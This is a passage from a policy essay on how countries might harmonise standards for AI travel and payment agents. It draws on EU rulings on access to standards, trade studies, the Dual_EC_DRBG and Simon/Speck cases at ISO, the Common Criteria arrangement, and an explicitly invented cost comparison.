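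Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission in 2018 for access to four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the publishers' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It also found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to learn what the standards require. It did not decide whether the standards are protected by copyright.

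In 2023 the US federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar result on different grounds, holding that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use under copyright law.

Standards bodies reply that sales fund the secretariats, ballots and editing, while experts' employers cover the experts' time. If sales stop, the money must come from taxes or members. ETSI gives its standards away and relies heavily on members' fees, which works but also gives large companies a reason to expect influence. The Court's argument is still better, because a user who has lost 40,000 miles should not have to buy a document to find out what the law required of her airline.

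The October proposal would write the rulings into legislation and put harmonised standards in free online repositories. According to Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, about 3,650 of some 27,000 European standards are harmonised. But if citation in the Official Journal makes an ISO/IEC standard free in Europe, ISO and IEC lose sales there and have less reason to let CEN offer it for citation. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists access to standards, and its effect on the use of international standards in EU law, among the difficulties that led to the revision.

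The right to read a finished standard does not extend to records of how it was drafted. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A regulator who wants only a few clauses on agents can avoid the price of the standard by copying them into the rule, with the publisher's permission, and naming the standard they came from. Such a clause can be short, for example "The service shall refuse an action outside the limits the user recorded."

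## Deciding which requirements should be the same everywhere

Regulators in Kenya and Japan could both adopt the sentence "The service shall refuse an action outside the limits the user recorded" without changing a word. They would probably disagree about how long an airline should keep its logs. Countries that want to coordinate their rules for agents have four options:

1. One international standard that every country adopts unchanged.
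2. A common baseline to which each country may add.
3. Mutual recognition of tests, with each country keeping its own rules.
4. Separate national rules, each with its own tests.

Different clauses of one standard can use different options.

### Who wants which option

Industry bodies argue for a single standard. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, calls for open standards "rather than a patchwork of proprietary fixes that leave gaps at the seams". One of his precedents is the chip card, which American card companies adopted years after the rest of the world and only after heavy fraud losses. FIDO would write part of the standard he wants, but the precedent supports his argument. While American shops still accepted magnetic stripes, a criminal could copy a card in a country with better security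 and use the copy in the United States.

Governments have tended towards the common baseline. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), governments accept each other's security certificates for IT products. The CCRA's *Vision Statement* bases this recognition on "the achievable common level" of shared requirements. Countries can agree on a modest list fairly quickly, and a country that wants more doesn't hold up the others. The British code for connected devices spread in much the same way.

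Exporters ask for mutual recognition. In Orgalim's *Mutual recognition on conformity assessment urgently needed* (2025), 19 industry associations from the EU and the UK called for an agreement that would cut costs by "slashing the unnecessary duplication of conformity assessments". Survey evidence supports them. A questionnaire sent to more than 8,000 EU exporters identified over 2,300 problems with certification abroad, and ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* notes that over 90% of these were at least partly about procedure, not the exporter's ability to meet the foreign standard.

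Few small countries can support a laboratory that tests AI agents, which gives them a practical reason to agree with the exporters. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025), Cyprus joined the CCRA in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, which means it accepts other members' certificates and issues none.

Part of the case for separate rules comes from Otsuka and colleagues, who compared rules on AI identity in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore. They warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency duties may break China's content-labelling rules, and that "harmonization will not resolve this" because the five disagree about what problem the rules should solve. They are probably right about content labels, but their argument applies much less to spending limits, since no government wants an airline to sell a 2,000-euro ticket to an agent authorized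 to spend only 600 euros.

### What shared standards do for trade

Schmidt and Steingress (2022) provide the best evidence on market access in *No double standards*. They built a database of more than a million voluntary product standards, almost half of them harmonised, and matched it with trade in individual products from 1995 to 2014 among 20 industrialised countries and several large emerging ones. Using difference-in-differences, they compared how trade in a product changed after two countries adopted the same standard with how it changed between countries that had not.

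A shared standard raised trade in the product by 0.59% on average. The effect is small, but in any given year it applied to more than 40% of the combinations of product and country pair. Schmidt and Steingress estimate that shared standards added 0.30 percentage points a year to growth in world trade, up to 13% of the growth in the period and five times the contribution of tariff cuts.

Countries may harmonise standards because they already trade a lot, and *International Standards and International Trade* notes that earlier work found causation running both ways. Schmidt and Steingress checked that trade in harmonised products had not been growing faster before harmonisation. They also got similar results when they used adoption by neighbouring countries to predict a country's own adoption, which removes much of the influence of its own trade.

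In French customs data, only the largest quarter of exporters sold more after harmonisation, by 1.1%, and harmonisation did not bring in new exporters. Schmidt and Steingress attribute this to the one-off cost of redesigning a product to fit a standard, which a large firm can spread over more sales. The same would probably happen with agents, because a company like Meta can afford a new consent screen much more easily than a three-person travel start-up can.

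Schmidt and Steingress cite Chen and Mattoo's finding that harmonisation and mutual recognition in Europe increased trade among the participants but could reduce exports from other countries. Poorer countries therefore have a strong interest in whose text becomes the common standard. *Help or Hindrance* reports that European standards with no ISO equivalent reduced African exports of textiles and clothing to the EU, while those aligned with ISO standards restricted them less.

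Mutual recognition has support too, though from narrower data. *Mutual Recognition of Accreditation* (Blind, Mangelsdorf and Wilson, 2013) uses gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, and looks for what explains the rest. In its data on food, drink and tobacco from 2000 to 2008, countries that recognised each other's quality management certificates traded more, and the benefit was greatest for access to rich markets. *The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (2018) extends the question to panel data from 1999 to 2012. IAF (2018) interprets that article as showing gains for developing countries, but IAF ran the recognition arrangement being studied.

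By contrast, *General equilibrium effects of technical non-tariff measures* (Fernández-Amador, Francois and Vogt, 2025) estimates that changes in technical regulations between 2012 and 2017 raised trade costs enough to reduce world trade by 1.4%.

All these studies concern goods. Changing an agent's token handler costs less than rebuilding a production line, so a shared rule may save an agent's maker less on design than it saves a manufacturer. It may save more on testing, because model updates may require an agent to be retested more often than a food factory is audited. The studies support the claim that common rules help trade, and mostly help big exporters, but they provide little evidence of how much an agent standard would add.

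### Dual_EC_DRBG, a flaw that became an international standard

Cryptographers have a different worry, that everyone who adopts a harmonised standard also adopts its flaws. Their usual example is Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm the NSA supplied for generating the random numbers that software uses to make secret keys.

The algorithm uses two fixed public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it holds a secret number *s*, outputs a value derived from *sQ*, and derives its next secret from *sP*. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. From one output, that person can recover *sQ* with a modest amount of guessing and multiply it by *d*. Since *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, they can then compute the next secret and predict every later output. Nobody else can do this, because finding *d* from *P* and *Q* alone is as hard as breaking the curve.

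*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG got into an ISO/IEC standard. By 2003, the ISO/IEC subcommittee SC 27 had its own draft standard on random numbers, which did not include Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted had approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It proposed that ISO instead develop a 153-page replacement, attached to its objection, that included Dual_EC_DRBG and its elliptic-curve points. SC 27 agreed, and the resulting standard, ISO/IEC 18031, came out in 2005.

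In October 2004, John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked a colleague at a security company where *Q* came from. The colleague replied that it was essentially the public key for some random private key, and that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating it another way. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. SC 27 nevertheless issued a new edition of its standard in 2011 that still contained the algorithm and its default points. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the ISO text current at the time also included a 2007 change that made the back door easier to use.

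In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified memos that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. That December, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013) told users to take note of the concerns and announced a review. The following April, NIST (2014) dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

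Bernstein and colleagues call this a takeover of the ISO standard, which is a fair description of the drafting, but harmonisation did not cause most of the damage. Dual_EC_DRBG was also a US standard, and it reached products mainly because NIST's text was free and the software company RSA Security made the algorithm a default in its library. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA 10 million dollars to do so. Separate national rules would have left the same algorithm in the same American software. The ISO/IEC edition gave a national design an international label, and it was sold at a price that Bernstein and colleagues say was high enough to discourage outside review.

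The equivalent danger for agents is in the defaults. A standard could name a root key that every airline must trust, a list of approved login services, or a central server that airlines must contact for every token check. Whoever controls that default could impersonate any agent or switch it off. No one can hide a key in a requirement on outcomes, such as refusing a purchase above the limit. A common standard should therefore make each default replaceable and explain how the committee chose it.

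### Simon and Speck, which SC 27 turned down

The same committee later showed that an international process can also stop a design that its members don't trust. In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and in October 2014 it proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight cryptography. Two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the project.

Experts from several countries asked for a design rationale, which normally explains which attacks the designers tried and why they thought the cipher would resist them. None appeared until 2017, and critics on the committee found that it mostly cited work by outsiders. The designers also declined to say whether the NSA knew of unpublished attacks.

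| Ballot or vote | For the ciphers | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee ballot, early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 26 |
| Second committee ballot, 2017 | 15 | 7 | not stated |
| Third committee ballot, early 2018 | 14 | 8 | not stated |
| Vote in Wuhan on cancelling, April 2018 | 4 (continue) | 8 (cancel) | 4 |

The threshold was two thirds, so the first and third ballots failed. The working group cancelled the project but stressed that it was not judging the ciphers' security. Nobody had broken the full versions. After Dual_EC_DRBG, the designers needed to explain more than usual to earn trust, but they explained less.

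The rejection was also incomplete. In November 2018, ISO published two standards that use Simon and Speck in radio-frequency tags, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. These came from a different subcommittee. A country that relies on one committee to keep out a doubtful design has to watch the others as well, and at least nine bodies are working on agents.

The security argument for separate rules is weaker than it first seems. Eight countries with good cryptographers protected dozens that had abstained. Separate rules can also create a weakness. If five countries require five different token formats, an international airline has to accept all of them, and an attacker can concentrate on the least secure one.

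### What a fixed rule does when agents change

Dual_EC_DRBG is also an example of how slowly a fixed text changes. SC 27 published it again in 2011, four years after the public warning. That edition was corrected in 2014, amended in 2017 and replaced in 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, which lists the dates but not the changes.

Agents will put more strain on such a process. A standard that allows at most 1% of prompt injection attacks to succeed might look strict in January and lax by December, after a new generation of models. The EU's authentication rule for online payments, which ties each approval to one amount and one payee, made sense for people shopping in 2019. It now hinders the use of signed mandates that may be safer than a password.

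A fixed rule can also decide who wins the market. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that several companies that filed comments with NIST are promoting their own designs as the foundation for agent identity. If NIST picked one, every other firm would have to build its products to work with it. Only one filer, an association of app developers called ACT, directly raised the effect on small firms, warning that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could lock them out. Wallsten and Oh Lam think capture is not yet a serious problem, because the filers come from many different layers of the business and no single layer dominates. But even a standard that no one group controls would leave firms whose products use another design at a disadvantage.

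Defenders of a single standard can answer that separate national rules are no faster to update. Five national rules also go out of date, each at a different time, and nobody coordinates the updates. This argument holds for rules about outcomes, but it holds for rules about mechanisms only if the body in charge can revise them within months, which the Model Context Protocol project can do and ISO can't.

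### Who can afford to help write the common text

The Simon and Speck project ran for three and a half years, and its working group met in Mexico, Malaysia, India, the United States, the United Arab Emirates, New Zealand, Germany and China. A country that wanted to follow that one dispute in person had to send a cryptographer to all eight countries. Many national bodies lack the expertise to judge every proposal and abstain or approve by default, so the 26 abstentions in the first ballot are unsurprising.

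Approving by default favors whoever arrives with a finished text, as the United States did in 2003 with its 153-page text. The NSA's designers later edited the draft on their own ciphers. A committee on agents could easily reduce the problem by barring designers from editing the project that assesses their design. It could also require written answers to technical questions before each ballot, so that countries that can't send delegates can at least read them.

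Rich countries have an economic reason to spend money on getting their own standards adopted abroad. *Harmonization versus Mutual Recognition* (Jørgensen and Schröder, 2014) models firms in separate markets that national standards have so far protected. Mutual recognition lets these firms export but also lets foreign rivals in. If a country's own standard becomes the only accepted one, its firms gain the foreign market without new competition at home. This is a theoretical result about a few large firms, but it fits China's push for WAPI and NIST's talk of American dominance.

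The rivalry has some benefits, since the two governments are suspicious of each other and read each other's drafts carefully. The harm falls on other countries. If American and Chinese companies ended up with incompatible ways to identify an agent, an airline in Nairobi would have to support both, and so would a Kenyan company that makes AI travel agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products for agent identity already use incompatible credentials and delegation rules.

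Smaller countries do not have to rely on ISO ballots for influence. The Japanese national body for SC 42 is on Wallsten and Oh Lam's list of those who commented to NIST. It was able to comment in writing, without travelling, on American guidance that other countries may later copy.

### What the Common Criteria arrangement achieved

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is the best precedent for mutual recognition in IT security. Under the Common Criteria, a government body certifies a product, such as a firewall, after a licensed laboratory has evaluated it. The Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, indicates how thorough the evaluation was. At EAL 2, the laboratory tests the product against its design. At EAL 4, it also examines source code and searches more rigorously for vulnerabilities.

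The arrangement dates from 2000 and originally covered certificates up to EAL 4. Cisco, which benefits from the arrangement because it sells network equipment, counted 26 countries that accepted each other's certificates. According to atsec (2012), a company that runs evaluation laboratories, buyers benefit because a vendor can spread the cost of one evaluation over the whole market, whereas a government that insists on its own evaluation bears the full cost.

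In September 2012 the members agreed to narrow the arrangement. One reason was a lack of trust. atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) concludes that some nations no longer trusted other nations' certificates at the higher levels, and that the arrangement had failed to establish a common standard of evaluation. The members themselves explained in the *Vision Statement* that evaluations needed to become comparable, reproducible and cheaper, and that this required shared requirements for each type of product. According to CCRA (2012), all members supported shared requirements, but two disagreed with limiting recognition to EAL 2 for products without them.

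The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, members recognise a certificate in full if it follows a "collaborative protection profile". This is a list of requirements and tests that governments, vendors and laboratories wrote together for one type of product. Otherwise, members recognise the certificate only up to Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 2, plus a component on how the vendor fixes flaws.

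Countries therefore kept recognising foreign test results that depended little on the laboratory's judgement, but recognised fewer of those that depended on it heavily. For agents, any competent laboratory can check whether an airline refuses a miles transfer, and will get the same answer. The result of an attack test with human experts depends on how good the experts are, so a country has reason to doubt a foreign laboratory that reports no successful attacks. Governments could recognise each other's tests of fixed limits now. Before they do the same for attack tests, they need a profile for each type of agent that sets a minimum number of attempts, hours and attack types.

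EU law leaves room for this, since Recital 127 of the EU AI Act (2024) favours recognising assessments by competent bodies outside the EU if those bodies meet the Act's requirements. The recital concerns high-risk systems, so it wouldn't cover the travel agent.

### An illustrative calculation for five markets

The figures below are invented to show how the options compare. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI travel agent in five countries. Adapting the product to one set of rules costs 40,000 euros, one full laboratory test costs 60,000, and paperwork costs 5,000 per country.

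The common-baseline case assumes that all five countries accept one baseline test and that each adds one requirement of its own, which costs 5,000 euros to build and 5,000 euros to test. The mutual-recognition case assumes that one laboratory tests the agent against all five sets of rules and charges 25,000 euros for each set after the first, because it can reuse its dummy accounts.

| Option (thousands of euros) | Adapting | One round of tests | Paperwork | Total, one round a year | Total, four rounds a year |
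|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard, one accepted test | 40 | 60 | 25 | 125 | 305 |
| One standard, but every country tests again | 40 | 300 | 25 | 365 | 1,265 |
| Common baseline with additions | 65 | 85 | 25 | 175 | 430 |
| Mutual recognition of tests only | 200 | 160 | 25 | 385 | 865 |
| Separate rules and tests | 200 | 300 | 25 | 525 | 1,425 |

A common standard that every country tests for itself costs slightly less than mutual recognition of five different rules if there is one round of tests a year, but almost 50% more if there are four. Agents need frequent tests because their models change, so accepting other countries' results is worth more for agents than for most products. A government that harmonises the text of its rules but insists on using its own laboratory loses most of the saving.

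National additions cost this company 50,000 to 125,000 euros a year across all five markets. That is a small expense for a large firm, and it lets each country keep one rule it cares about. It would be a noticeable expense for a start-up with a million euros in revenue, which could not afford to enter five markets with separate rules. The table omits the value of the additions to the people they protect and the cost of writing the common standard.

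### Four questions for each requirement

It makes little sense to choose one option for a whole standard. A drafter should split each clause into its smallest parts, because a sentence like "The airline shall keep signed logs for two years and report thefts within 24 hours" contains at least four decisions. She can then put these questions to each part:

1. **Do systems in different countries have to understand each other for it to work?** If so, use one international specification.
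2. **Is the threat the same everywhere?** If so, put the required outcome in a common baseline.
3. **Does it encode a national choice about risk or liability?** If so, leave that part to each country.
4. **How soon will it be out of date?** If that is sooner than the committee can revise it, keep it out of the main text and let a faster body maintain it.

If the answers to the first three questions are all no, a national rule does little harm, but the country should still accept foreign tests.

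A government that wants to protect a local company can abuse the third question by calling anything a national choice. A drafter can ask the government to identify the risk or loss that differs in its country, and to publish its added requirement with a test that a foreign laboratory can run. Trade law, where it applies, already requires something similar. For example, a country whose airlines check tokens without a central server has a relevant difference, but a country that only prefers a domestic token format does not.

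| Requirement | Must systems match? | Same threat? | National choice? | Ages within | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token format | Yes | Yes | No | A few years | One international specification, which laws do not name |
| Test method | Results must be comparable | Mostly | The pass mark | Attacks: months. Statistics: decades | Common method, recognised results, attacks that laboratories renew |
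| Payment limit | Yes, for the meaning of the fields | Yes | Who pays, and when to ask again | Many years | Common duty to refuse, national amounts and refunds |
| Log retention | Only the reference number | Yes | The period | Many years | Common contents, national period |
| Incident reporting | The form | Yes | Deadline and recipient | A few years | Common definition and form, national deadlines |

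Token formats should be the same everywhere, because an airline's server can't accept an agent's token if it can't read the format. But the history of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized and later withdrew over a suspected backdoor, is a reason to leave the format to the IETF rather than write it into law. The IETF can replace a format without new legislation.

The calculations for a test's sample size are the same everywhere, but attacks differ between countries and change over time. For example, a fake notice from a Japanese railway tests an agent in Japan better than a translated American notice. The common standard should therefore specify the statistical methods and the report format, and require each laboratory to add new attacks in the local language. Countries can set different pass marks and still use the same report, provided it gives the attack success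 rate and not only "pass".

Payment limits divide most clearly into international and national requirements. A 600-euro limit should mean the same thing in Lisbon and Singapore, and so should the duty to refuse any payment above it. Each country still decides who bears a loss, because no standards committee has the authority to settle that. A country where fraud is common may also want phone confirmation for payments above 300 euros, while another may want none because it would shut out people without smartphones.

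Countries weigh the benefits and risks of keeping logs differently. A long retention period helps a customer who notices a missing ticket after eight months, but it also leaves a detailed record of her travel that a thief or a government could find. An investigator tracing an agent's actions across three countries needs the same fields in every log, but the retention periods can differ. The international standard might set a minimum period short enough to comply with strict privacy laws and let each country extend it.

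Incident reporting benefits the most from a common definition of an incident, ideally one based on the incident's effect. Without it, national totals can't be compared, and an agent's maker may have to report a theft of airline miles in one country but not in another. The deadline and the authority that receives the report should differ by country because they depend on national institutions. The form should be the same everywhere, because a small company responding to an ongoing attack can send one form to five regulators but probably can't fill in five different forms.
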